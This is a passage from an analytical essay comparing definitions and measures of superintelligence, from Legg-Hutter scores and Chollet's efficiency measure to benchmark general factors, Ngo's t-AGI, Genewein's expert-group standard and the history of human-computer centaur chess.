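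Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that average performance over all computable worlds may not be the relevant measure for an AI that has to be useful in this one. They suggest restricting the tasks to those of "current and future human interest". An evaluator could drop all other tasks, but this would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal. The evaluator could instead give the interesting tasks more weight, and they note that one way to do this is to choose a different reference machine.

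This restriction brings humans back into the definition, but only to choose the tasks. People would not be the comparison group, so a machine's score could still rise far past the best person's. Someone would have to decide whose interests count and how much. Including "future" interests is also awkward, because a superintelligence could influence what people become interested in and so change its own test. Still, Leike and Hutter's results mean that someone has to choose the weights in any case. Choosing them openly, by what people care about, seems better than hiding the choice in the design of a reference machine.

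Another objection is that the score doesn't depend on how much time or memory the agent uses. The environment waits for the agent's move, so an agent that takes a billion years to choose each action scores the same as one that chooses the same actions in a second each. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table. A table of that kind could get a high Legg-Hutter score.

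Legg and Hutter accept this. They write that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They treat efficiency as a separate and important property, and point out that agents that learn quickly from little data do score higher. This is a reasonable account of what "intelligence" means, but it is less helpful for judging whether a machine could outdo a research institute by next year, since that depends on how fast the machine runs and how much it costs to run.

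The "no free lunch" objection, which Legg and Hutter attribute to Edmonds and other critics, fails more clearly. The objection is that universal intelligence is impossible because a theorem of that name implies that all methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. That average gives every problem the same weight, whereas the Legg-Hutter score weights problems unequally.

### Optimization power in bits

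In *Optimization*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed ranking all possible outcomes by how much an agent wants them, then finding the share that are at least as good as the one it achieved. The agent's optimization power is the base-2 logarithm of one divided by that share, so a smaller share means higher optimization power. If only one in a million possible outcomes is at least as good, the agent's optimization power is about 20 bits.

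Suppose a van has to leave a depot, make ten deliveries and finish at the last one. There are 3,628,800 possible orders. A human dispatcher finds the 1,000th shortest route, so about 1 order in 3,629 is at least as good, which comes to 11.8 bits. A machine finds the shortest route, so only 1 order in 3,628,800 is at least as good, which comes to 21.8 bits. The machine scores 10 bits higher because the set of orders at least as good as its route is about 1,000 times smaller.

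The calculation uses no human standard, but the problem itself limits the score, because no planner can get more than 21.8 bits out of ten deliveries. The bits also measure how a route ranks among the alternatives rather than how many miles it saves, so the machine's route might be only 1% shorter. The totals depend on which outcomes are listed, though the gap between two planners is less sensitive to this. If the list included only the 10,000 shortest routes, the totals would fall to 13.3 and 3.3 bits, and the machine would still be ahead by 10.

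Shane Legg objected in the comments on *Optimization* that the size of a target is a poor guide to how hard it is to hit. A tiny target in a huge space is easy to find if every step downhill leads towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space may be practically impossible to find if nothing indicates where to look. Another commenter, Phil Goetz, gave the example of finding the point closest to zero. Adding dimensions can make the space, and with it the number of bits, as large as one likes without making the problem any harder.

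Yudkowsky replied that difficulty, power and intelligence are separate. He argued that Deep Blue was a more powerful optimizer than Kasparov, even if its programmers needed only to press a button to win another game. He defined intelligence more narrowly, as optimization power divided by the resources used. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, written the following month, he added that intelligence must work across domains. This answers part of Legg's objection, because a simple program that can only walk downhill would fail in other domains. But one cannot tell from the number of bits alone whether the planner was brilliant or the problem was easy. Dividing by resources would also make Legg and Hutter's rat more intelligent than the person, a consequence they rejected.

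To be above human in power, a machine would need to score more bits than a person pursuing the same goal from the same starting point. A comparison of intelligence would also have to count the time, computing power and materials each used. Both comparisons require knowing what the agent wants. A string of 30 coin flips may look random, but it would be a one-in-a-billion success for an agent that wanted exactly that string. They also require a baseline, which is what would have happened otherwise. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review, uses either the outcome if the agent does nothing or the outcome of some default action, and these could give quite different numbers of bits.

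All this is easy for a delivery round, but nobody can list the possible outcomes of a scientific career or a government's economic policy. Yudkowsky says that exact measurement is impossible outside small, formal domains. He also points out that someone who judges plans by their expected results will underestimate the plans of a mind that has a better picture of the world. That is likely to happen when people judge a superintelligence.

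### Chollet's efficiency of learning

The AI researcher François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that performance is the wrong thing to measure. Developers can buy skill at a known task by building in the answers or by adding training data. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably within days. Chollet locates intelligence in the process that acquires skills, and defines it as the efficiency with which a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into new skills. In outline, each task contributes

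skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

multiplied by a value for how much the task matters, and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts learning. Experience is the relevant new information that it receives in training, on the same scale. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that neither the system's starting state nor the simplest answer to the training examples supplies.

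Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5. The first has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.4, so its ratio is 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The second has priors of 0.4 and experience of 1.6, so its ratio is 0.5 ÷ (0.4 + 1.6) = 0.25. They would get the same mark on an exam, but the first is four times as intelligent on this task by Chollet's measure.

Chollet thinks that any sensible use of Legg and Hutter's formula must refer to people, although the formula itself does not. He rejects their single absolute scale and calls a human frame of reference "necessary", because human intelligence is specialised. People are very good at finding a short route through a modest number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest point left. A test made of longest-route problems would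 rate people as poor thinkers, and the mathematics gives no grounds for rejecting that test. Chollet therefore recommends tasks that matter to people, and test-takers whose built-in knowledge resembles what humans are born with, such as a sense of objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry.

On this view, a machine could exceed humans by learning human tasks from less experience than people need, or by learning efficiently over a wider range of tasks. Chollet sees no reason to think that human efficiency is an upper limit. Calculating the comparison would require the shortest solution to each task, which is uncomputable for the same reason as K. It would also require a measure of how much relevant knowledge a person is born with and how much they have learned since, and developmental psychologists have not even settled what is innate.

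In practice, Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles take the place of the formula. They are easy for people but hard to solve by memorisation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

Some of the disagreement with the performance-based definitions is over whether to measure the finished system or the process that produced it. Genewein and colleagues make a similar distinction when they say that AIXI should be compared with a model's architecture and training algorithm, not with the trained model. The choice could change whether a model is judged more intelligent than a person. Suppose a model trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime outperforms every expert in every field, but needs thousands of examples to learn an unfamiliar game that a child picks up in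 two rounds. It would be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, but Chollet's measure could still rank it below the child on that game.

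## Whether intelligence is one quantity, and whether a mind can be better in kind

A machine could meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and still learn a new game more slowly than a child, so "more intelligent" may not name a single property. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kelly (2017) argues that intelligence is a bundle of many abilities and concludes that "smarter than humans" is a "meaningless concept". Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus from least to most intelligent. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it can't do most of what people can. Kelly also thinks that a mind built to do everything will do each thing worse than a specialist, and that no single machine will outperform people at everything they do.

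There are many abilities, but Kelly's conclusion does not follow from that alone. The abilities might rise and fall together, in which case one number would capture most of the differences between minds. Even if they didn't, one mind could be better than another at all of them.

### The general factor in human test scores

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single "general intelligence", or g, explains this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews the evidence since then. In a typical set of tests, the best single weighted sum of the scores accounts for 40–60% of the variance in people's scores. Versions of g from independently designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95.

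This share depends on how closely the tests correlate. If every pair among k tests has the same correlation r, the share is

(1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k.

For twelve unrelated tests, it is 1/12, or about 8%. A correlation of 0.4 raises it to 45%, and a correlation of 0.8 raises it to 82%.

General intelligence, or g, accounts for 40–60% of the variance, which leaves about half to narrower abilities, so two people with the same g can have quite different strengths. A common factor also doesn't prove a common cause. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that if each test draws on many small abilities, and different tests share some of them, the scores will correlate even if no general ability exists. Other psychologists think that separate abilities help each other develop, as reading builds vocabulary and vocabulary makes reading easier. The cause hardly matters for ranking people, but it matters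 for machines, because their abilities may have other causes and so may not correlate in the same way.

### A common factor in AI benchmarks

Researchers have run the same kind of analysis on AI models, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used language models' scores on standard benchmarks, while *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested models on creative work. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) included benchmarks that imitate paid professional work and counted a model separately at each reasoning setting. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined the data behind an index that combines 39 benchmarks.

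| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | 81.5% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 benchmarks | 79.4% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About half |

Most of these shares are higher than the human figure, but they don't show that models have more general intelligence than people. If a psychologist tested children aged 5 to 15 together, their scores in arithmetic, vocabulary and drawing would all correlate strongly, because older children do better at all three. Newer models likewise do better than older ones on nearly every benchmark. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share fell from 90% to 77%. When Zhu made a similar adjustment,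 the main factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the margin of error included no fall at all. A large common factor therefore seems to remain even among models of the same age.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, offers two explanations for such a factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, but developers work on all of them because customers want versatile models. Both worlds would produce much the same scores. Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent world in a small second factor that it named "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models of 2024 and 2025 stood out on long tasks that involved operating computers, but not on vision or advanced mathematics. Anthropic had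 concentrated on coding, and the improvement had not fully carried over to other abilities.

Studies also disagree about how many factors there are. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors across 60 models and 44 tasks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found up to three that were larger than chance would produce, the largest of which explained almost 70% of the variance. The count depends partly on the rule for deciding which factors are too small to keep.

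A more practical test is whether extra factors improve predictions. Zhu predicted each professional-work benchmark from the other eleven. The average of those eleven explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using over 4,000 models, and adopted one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. In tests on held-back answers, this structure assigned a higher probability of being correct to a correct answer than to a wrong one about 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a general factor alone. One number summarizes today's models well, but it leaves out some real differences.

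Krakauer argues that the general factor is now weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, its share of the variance fell from 92% among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024, but the earlier group had eight models and the later one only four. He also reports that after he removed the general factor from five benchmarks, the remaining correlations were mostly negative, with an average of −0.24. Most of this negative average is a result of the method, because removing a factor that weights five tests almost equally leaves remainders that add up to nearly zero for each model, which forces their average correlation to about −1/4. The pattern among pairs of tests is more informative, with mathematics and graduate-level science still positively correlated.

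All these studies compare models with one another. A factor that ranks people and another that ranks models do not together form a single scale that ranks both, because people and models have different patterns of strengths.

### Comparing ability profiles without a scale

Dominance avoids this difficulty because to dominate another mind, a mind only has to match it at every ability on a list and beat it at one or more. The table gives invented scores for a person and two machines.

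| | Mathematics | Writing | Reading pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Machine A | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Machine B | 10 | 9 | 3 |

Machine A dominates the person because it ties on pictures and scores higher on the other two abilities. This holds whatever weight each ability gets, and it would still hold if someone squared all the mathematics scores, because only the order within each column matters. So "smarter than this person" is meaningful here even though there are three dimensions.

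Neither machine dominates the other, and the same is true of Machine B and the person. With equal weights, B averages 7.3 and the person averages 6. If pictures count for 70% of the total and the other two abilities for 15% each, the person leads by 7.1 to 4.95. Kelly's objection applies to cases like this one. Calling B more intelligent requires deciding how much each ability matters.

Dominance becomes rarer as the list of abilities grows. If two minds' abilities were unrelated and ties never happened, one would dominate the other on a list of ten abilities in only one of 512 comparisons on average. Dominance is much more common if the abilities share a strong common factor. No agent dominates another over all computable environments, so the list also has to be limited to tasks that someone cares about. If a definition requires superiority on only "virtually all" tasks, one trivial failure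 doesn't disqualify a machine, but someone has to judge which failures are trivial.

Kelly's trade-offs apply to designs with the same resources. A chess engine will probably beat a general system at chess if both use the same computing power. But people are generalists too, and their brains are small and run on about 20 watts. A general machine with far more resources could lose to the best specialised program in every field and still outperform every human being.

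### Chalmers's argument without intelligence

Good's intelligence explosion seems to require that intelligence be a single quantity, and that having more of it lead to further increases. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 essay, objects that Bostrom's 2014 book switches between different senses of "intelligence" when arguing for this kind of growth. Bostrom means the whole range of human cognitive abilities, including design, when he argues that a superintelligence would be better than people at designing AI. But he treats intelligence as one measurable quantity when he argues that the superintelligence's intelligence would then grow exponentially.

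The philosopher David Chalmers had already found a way round this. Chalmers (2010), in *Singularity*, restates the argument using two capacities, G and H, neither of which has to be intelligence. He makes three assumptions:

- Increases in G bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to create systems with G.
- People can create a system with more G than they have.
- H is a capacity that people care about, and large enough increases in G always bring certain small increases in H.

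If nothing interferes, G explodes, and H does too as a result. Programming ability is one of his candidates for G, and H might be some kind of reasoning.

The argument depends on a correlation between G and H, which needs separate evidence for each capacity H. Chalmers finds the correlation more plausible for doing science than for being happy. The benchmark studies give it some support for reasoning and mathematics, but the Claude models show that a developer can make a model unusually good at coding without making it equally good at advanced mathematics. Chalmers says the correlation need not hold for every system, as long as it holds across some type that people can build.

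Chalmers considers the first assumption the most crucial, because returns may diminish. If each generation of machines has 10% more G than the last, the 49th will have over 100 times as much G as people. But if the gains start at 10% and halve each time, G will never rise more than about 21% above the starting point. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that Chalmers and Bostrom both rely on implausible assumptions about growth. Chalmers also concedes that an explosion on one scale may not be one on another, such as a logarithmic scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that even a single capability has no natural unit. Chalmers's argument doesn't need a single measure of intelligence, but it still needs a measure of G on which growth is meaningful.

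### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Minds can also be better in different ways. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide, summarises the three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom distinguishes in his 2014 book. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, though it is disputed whether a company could count as one. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, and need not be faster at other tasks.

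A mind that ran 1,000 times faster than a person could do eight years of thinking in about three days. A thousand people could match that only on a decomposable task, one that they could split into parts, work on separately and then combine. If a tenth of the work had to happen in sequence, they would finish less than ten times faster than one person, even if coordination took no time. But a fast mind gains little when it has to wait for physical processes such as experiments, while a thousand people can watch a thousand experiments at once.

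According to the guide, computer components are about ten million times faster than neurons and can exchange signals about two million times faster. Genewein and colleagues add that current language models can take in several books in seconds, and that an AI's working memory could be far larger than a person's. Developers can also copy an AI with everything it has learned, so one fast mind could quickly become a large group.

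Bostrom calls the tasks that a form of superintelligence can do immediately its direct reach, which differs among the three forms. A speed superintelligence could finish a long calculation the same day, while a collective one could monitor every hospital in a country. Their indirect reach also includes whatever they could do after building the other forms, and Bostrom expects it to be the same for all three. For example, a fast mind could spend one calendar year, which would be a thousand years of its own time, designing a better kind of mind.

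This assumes that it would succeed, but a fast mind with only human ideas might never find a better design, and building one also takes materials and calendar time. Oddly, if people can build a superintelligence, their indirect reach is also the same as its own. Genewein and colleagues notice this problem in their own definition. Humans could in theory match a superintelligence at any task by building one and handing it the task, so a comparison that leaves tools unspecified could end in a tie by definition. Their definition therefore allows the human side only the technology of 2010.

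### Whether some thoughts are beyond people

The dispute over quality is about whether more time and more people could make up for a missing ability. Bostrom gives the example of a dog, which could not learn calculus in any number of years, even with a faster brain. He also points to people who lack a particular ability. Someone with congenital amusia, for example, may be unable to recognise a familiar tune but have no trouble with other kinds of thinking. If effort cannot make up for such gaps, all humans may share some that they would find hard to notice. *Satori Before Singularity* argues that human cognition does have a specific limitation, which a more intelligent machine might overcome.

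The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He starts from the fact that a universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can also follow any program, and so could in principle carry out any computation a superintelligence performs. Deutsch similarly argues that a mind either can create and improve explanations or cannot, and that a mind with this ability can eventually reach any explanation there is. On this view, the comparison with dogs is misleading, because people have crossed a threshold that dogs have not, and there is no higher one.

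A person can follow a program without understanding what it does. A clerk, for example, could work through a proof symbol by symbol and have no idea why the theorem is true. The claim about explanations therefore needs its own support. The best evidence is that people have come to understand things their ancestors never needed to understand, such as quantum mechanics. But this evidence includes only the explanations people have found, and they have no list of the ones they have failed to think of.

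Even if Deutsch is right in principle, his condition about time and memory is very hard to meet. Kelly makes this objection to universal computation in general, pointing out that all thinking is equivalent only "if you ignore time".

A person who performed one simple operation a second, 16 hours a day for 80 years, would complete about 1.7 billion. A language model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) needs about 200 billion operations to produce one token (a word or part of a word), so doing the same work by hand would take about 120 lifetimes. If the person spent those hours reading at 250 words a minute, they could read about 7 billion words. Collections of training text have reached three trillion tokens, which would take more than 300 lifetimes to read.

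Writing things down can make up for a small working memory, but only by adding steps. People can keep about four unrelated items in mind at once. To check every pair among 1,000 facts for contradictions, a person would have to make 499,500 comparisons. At ten seconds each, that is nearly three months of 16-hour days. Some contradictions appear only when three facts are considered together, and checking every group of three at the same pace would take about 79 years.

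Errors are a smaller problem. A person who makes a mistake in one step out of 1,000 has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing 10,000 steps without one. Doing every step three times and taking the majority answer raises that chance to 97%, as long as the mistakes are independent. This triples the work but makes long calculations possible, which supports Deutsch's view that human limits come from limited resources.

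Understanding an explanation may also take far less time than finding it. Finding the two prime factors of a large number can take a long search, but anyone can check them with one multiplication. If a superintelligence's theories were short, people might learn them in a week even if they could never have discovered them. If even the shortest version of a theory ran to a billion pages, nobody could grasp it as a whole, though a person could still check any page.

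The two sides disagree less than they seem to, and both could be right. Deutsch denies that any explanation is beyond people in principle, whereas Bostrom's definition of quality requires only that there be some tasks people cannot do in practice. Deutsch might add that people can extend themselves with computers, but then the comparison is with a person plus a computer. An unaided person who needed 120 lifetimes to produce one word of the machine's answer could not do the task in practice.

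### Limits on any mind

Kelly asks why human intelligence could not already be at or near the maximum. Chalmers thinks this is implausible, and the known limits on thinking give no reason to expect a maximum at the human level. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit: physics, real time, the difficulty of manipulating matter, ignorance, computational complexity and logic.

Physics limits how fast signals travel and how little energy a computation can use. Light needs about 67 milliseconds to go halfway round the Earth, so a mind spread over the planet could not act as quickly as one in a single building. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A machine at that limit, running on the brain's 20 watts, could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Common estimates of the number of signals between neurons each second are millions of times lower, so physics allows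 far more computation than the brain does on the same power.

The need to run physical experiments in real time may matter sooner. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, unless a simulation is accurate enough to replace it. Kelly makes the same point about cell metabolism, which thinking can't speed up, and about particle physics, where even physicists 1,000 times smarter would learn nothing new without a collider. A superintelligence could choose better experiments and need fewer of them, but it would still have to wait for the results.

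Ignorance can also limit a mind that reasons perfectly. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow. If errors doubled every two days, measurements 1,000 times more accurate would extend a forecast by only about 20 days.

Logic sets some absolute limits. No program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If a computer could list a set of consistent axioms that includes basic arithmetic, those axioms would still leave some questions about arithmetic unsettled. People have no known way around these limits either.

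Computational complexity concerns how quickly the work grows as problems get larger. Some of its supposed limits are only conjectures. One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerned 3-SAT, the problem of choosing "true" or "false" for each of n variables so that a list of short conditions all hold. The hypothesis held that the number of steps must grow exponentially with n in the worst case. An AI system at OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the refutation came with a computer-checked proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic (2026) published a refutation by its own model in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Genewein and colleagues call such results "candidate refutations", but the computer-checked proof makes that caution unnecessary. Many proofs that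 other problems are hard assumed the hypothesis, so they no longer show that those problems are hard.

Refuting the hypothesis does not make such puzzles easy. An algorithm that needed 2^√n steps would also violate it. With 10,000 variables, that algorithm would take about 10³⁰ steps instead of a number with 3,011 digits, but a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would still take 40,000 years. Whether P equals NP, which Genewein and colleagues do list, remains open. If P does not equal NP, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT puzzle in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of n. Complexity therefore still belongs on their list, but the refutation of a hypothesis that so many proofs relied on is a reason to treat unproved limits with caution.

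Other complexity limits do have proofs. For chess generalised to boards of any size, the time needed to find a perfect move grows faster than any fixed power of the board's size. But this is a worst-case limit, and Genewein and colleagues note that approximate solutions often do well with far less computation. Stockfish does not play perfect chess even on a standard board, but it still beats every human player.

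## Which experts, how many, and with what time and tools

Stockfish beats individual human players, which is different from beating a team. Several definitions of superintelligence compare it with a group of people, but the groups they describe are very different.

### Why a company is not a superintelligence

In 1998 Bostrom did not count companies or research communities as superintelligences, even though they can do things that no single person can. He did not regard them as intellects, and he thought that in many fields they do much worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

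Bostrom's exclusion holds even if the community appoints its best talker to handle conversation, because that person only equals the best individual, whereas a superintelligence has to be much better. A group that can always hand a task to its best member does, however, never have to do worse than that member. Genewein and colleagues build this into their definition of a collective as the best that people recruited from the whole world could hypothetically achieve, whether through one individual or a group of the ideal size.

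It is harder to say what makes something an intellect. The network of computers that Bostrom allowed also consists of many parts that exchange messages. Presumably those parts must be more tightly integrated than a company's employees, but he did not say how tightly.

Bostrom's definition does not count groups as superintelligences, but it does not require a machine to outperform them either. A machine could therefore meet the definition and still do worse than a company at tasks that no individual can do.

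### Eight billion people for a year

The AI researcher Richard Ngo specifies both the time and the number of people in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). He calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-minute AGI would have to beat them at tasks such as answering questions about a short text, and a one-hour AGI at tasks such as sitting exams or diagnosing patients. A one-month AGI would have to write large pieces of software and make new scientific discoveries. Ngo stops at a year because he thinks people can almost always divide longer projects, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, into pieces that don't require a view of the whole.

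A (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n people who work together for time t. Ngo typically thinks of a superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would beat everyone alive working together for a year. A (t, 1)-AGI meets a higher standard than a t-AGI, because it has to beat every individual rather than just most experts.

A larger group is harder to beat only if it can ignore its surplus members. Eight billion people form about 3 × 10¹⁹ pairs, so if everyone had to consult everyone else, they would finish nothing in a year, and if all the farmers joined in, they would starve. Genewein and colleagues remark that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had had to farm, hunt or gather to survive. The sensible assumption is that humanity organises itself as well as possible, with most people keeping the rest fed and supplied. On that assumption, a machine that beats eight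 billion people given a year also beats any smaller group given the same time.

In the comments below his essay, Ngo explains that the deadline applies only to the people, while the AI can take any amount of time. He also ignores how many copies of the AI are running. He suggests that a principled version would account for the fraction of the world's computing power the AI needs, but he expects that a system able to do a task at all will almost always need only a negligible fraction.

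The comparison also depends on what the experts know before the test begins. One commenter pointed out that the physicist Edward Witten could answer many questions about string theory in a second, using intuitions built up over years. The commenter had spent a month or two working out how to design a new kind of lidar (a laser-ranging sensor), and could then immediately list the consequences of any proposed change. Ngo replied that the research was a one-month task, and that it would be unfair to test an AI on the questions an expert had just spent a month studying. This rule is reasonable for a single project but hard to apply to a career. Becoming a surgeon takes far longer than a year, so surgeons in a one-year contest would draw on many years of training that t does not count.

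### A research field with the technology of 2010

Genewein and colleagues choose a much smaller group and give it more time. Their superintelligence has to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and cultural artifacts (such as textbooks) available in 2010. The group is about the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation. A group of 30,000 would put in 300,000 person-years, compared with eight billion in Ngo's version. Neither test is harder in every case. If a problem takes three years of sequential steps, all of humanity could not solve it in one year, but the smaller group might solve it in ten.

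The 2010 date is there because people with better tools are harder to beat. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes a randomised study in which 101 American physicians scored higher on medical cases when they could use GPT-5.4 than when they had only conventional resources. A machine that beat these doctors when they worked without AI might lose to them when they had it. If the human side could always use the latest tools, a machine could lose its status as a superintelligence without getting any worse. The date also stops people from forcing a tie by building their own superintelligence, which Genewein and colleagues judge could not be done in ten years with 2010 technology.

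They do not say whether the group may invent new tools as it works, which could make a large difference. Researchers took about ten years from 2010 to produce the version of AlphaFold that predicted most protein shapes accurately. They relied on chips that a much larger industry had developed in the meantime, so a group of 30,000 might not have managed it alone.

The cut-off also applies only to the people. A machine built in 2026 has learned from sixteen years of research that the group may not read, so part of its lead would come from discoveries people made after 2010. This advantage grows every year, and by 2050 a fairly ordinary system might beat the group on many problems because it had read the solutions. Giving both sides knowledge from the same year would be fairer, but if that year kept advancing, the human standard would again change over time.

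### When adding people no longer helps

Genewein and colleagues also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, which needs no date. A system would qualify if it performed virtually the same alone as it did with a large group of people.

Making human experts obsolete is a stricter standard than outperforming them. Suppose a machine solves 95 of 100 research problems and a large group of experts solves 60, including three of the five the machine missed. The machine easily outperforms the group, but together they can solve 98, so the experts are not yet obsolete.

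Genewein and colleagues prefer their main definition partly because this alternative sets a higher bar, possibly much higher if AI keeps increasing what people can do. They also think it invites a misunderstanding, because even if people could add no thinking of their own to a machine's work, someone would still have to use the machine to produce things that people find worthwhile. This objection applies more to the name than to the test. A bigger problem is that the test's result depends on how well people and the machine work together, which varies a great deal.

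### The rise and decline of human-computer teams in chess

Chess players have competed with computer help for longer than anyone. In June 1998, Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, in which both could consult a computer. According to a history by a player who writes as Ozymandias (2019), eight "freestyle" tournaments with $132,000 in prizes let people and computers enter in any combination between 2005 and 2008. Players called the mixed teams centaurs.

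Two American amateurs with three computers won the 2005 event, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. In a passage reproduced in *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*, Kasparov concluded that weak players with a machine and a good method had beaten both a strong computer alone and strong players with a machine and a worse method. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, later compared individual players' results across ordinary, centaur and engine tournaments. They found that skill at working with engines was unrelated or negatively related to skill at chess. The best experts in a field may therefore not form the strongest group once they can use AI.

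Even in those years, the centaurs' advantage depended on the measure used. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, graded the moves from all eight tournaments with a later engine. His *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* ranks centaurs against computers that played alone in the same period. Centaurs gave 85 of the 100 best performances as measured by how often they chose the later engine's move, but slightly less than half of the best as measured by average size of error.

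By 2014 centaurs had only a small lead over engines playing alone. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reported on a tournament that Nickel was directing. After 18 rounds, centaurs had won 24 games against engines, lost 13 and drawn 59. If the two sides had been equally strong, one of them would have led by at least that much about one time in ten. Centaurs had the white pieces in 20 of their 24 wins, and Nickel thought they had almost no advantage over engines when they gained nothing from the opening.

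The people contributed more than chess judgment. They also compared several engines, often on more than one computer, and decided how long to run each one. They could get this wrong. One centaur missed a winning move because several engines rated it as no better than a draw. In a later test on an ordinary machine, Stockfish found the move in three minutes.

A 2017 event attracted many more engines, and about 89% of the games were draws. In *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, Ozymandias calculated the players' ratings after 20 rounds. Among those who had played nearly every round in the same mode, the top five were within 13 points of each other. With a 13-point gap, the stronger player should score about 52%. The tournament's records listed three of the five as centaurs.

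People add more to a chess engine's play when they have more time. Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013) cites players who thought that people no longer improved on the engine at 90 minutes a game but still did at a day per move. That is roughly the pace of correspondence chess, whose rules allow engines. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes how Edwards used to win such games by preparing ideas that the engines of the time could not find. Engines based on neural networks mostly ended that. In the world championship final that he won, players drew 119 of the 136 games. According to *Stockfish vs. Stockfish* (2023), only three of the other 17 results were genuine wins, and two of those were due to one-move blunders. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that by 2025 about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments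 were draws.

All these draws are between human-engine teams, so they do not directly compare a team with an engine alone. But if people still contributed much, the better teams would beat the worse ones. Either people now add almost nothing, or the engines play so close to perfectly that no contribution can turn a draw into a win. In the second case, known as a ceiling effect, a chess engine could pass the human obsolescence test because its play can hardly be improved, and we would learn little from its passing about how far it exceeds people.

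In centaur chess, one of the human partner's last useful jobs was choosing between engines that disagreed. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) reports that a program now does this.

### Experiments with experts who use AI

Outside chess, the broadest evidence comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to collect and combine experiments on people working with generative AI. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. In the 171 comparisons where experimenters also tested the AI alone, the human-AI pairs scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

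The relevant cases for a comparison with a superintelligence are those in which the AI is the stronger partner. The same researchers examined these cases separately in a 2024 analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that human-AI pairs in that analysis outperformed the better partner by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was stronger, but fell short by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%.

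Medical trials with newer models are a little more favourable to human-AI pairs. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. However, doctors with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone.

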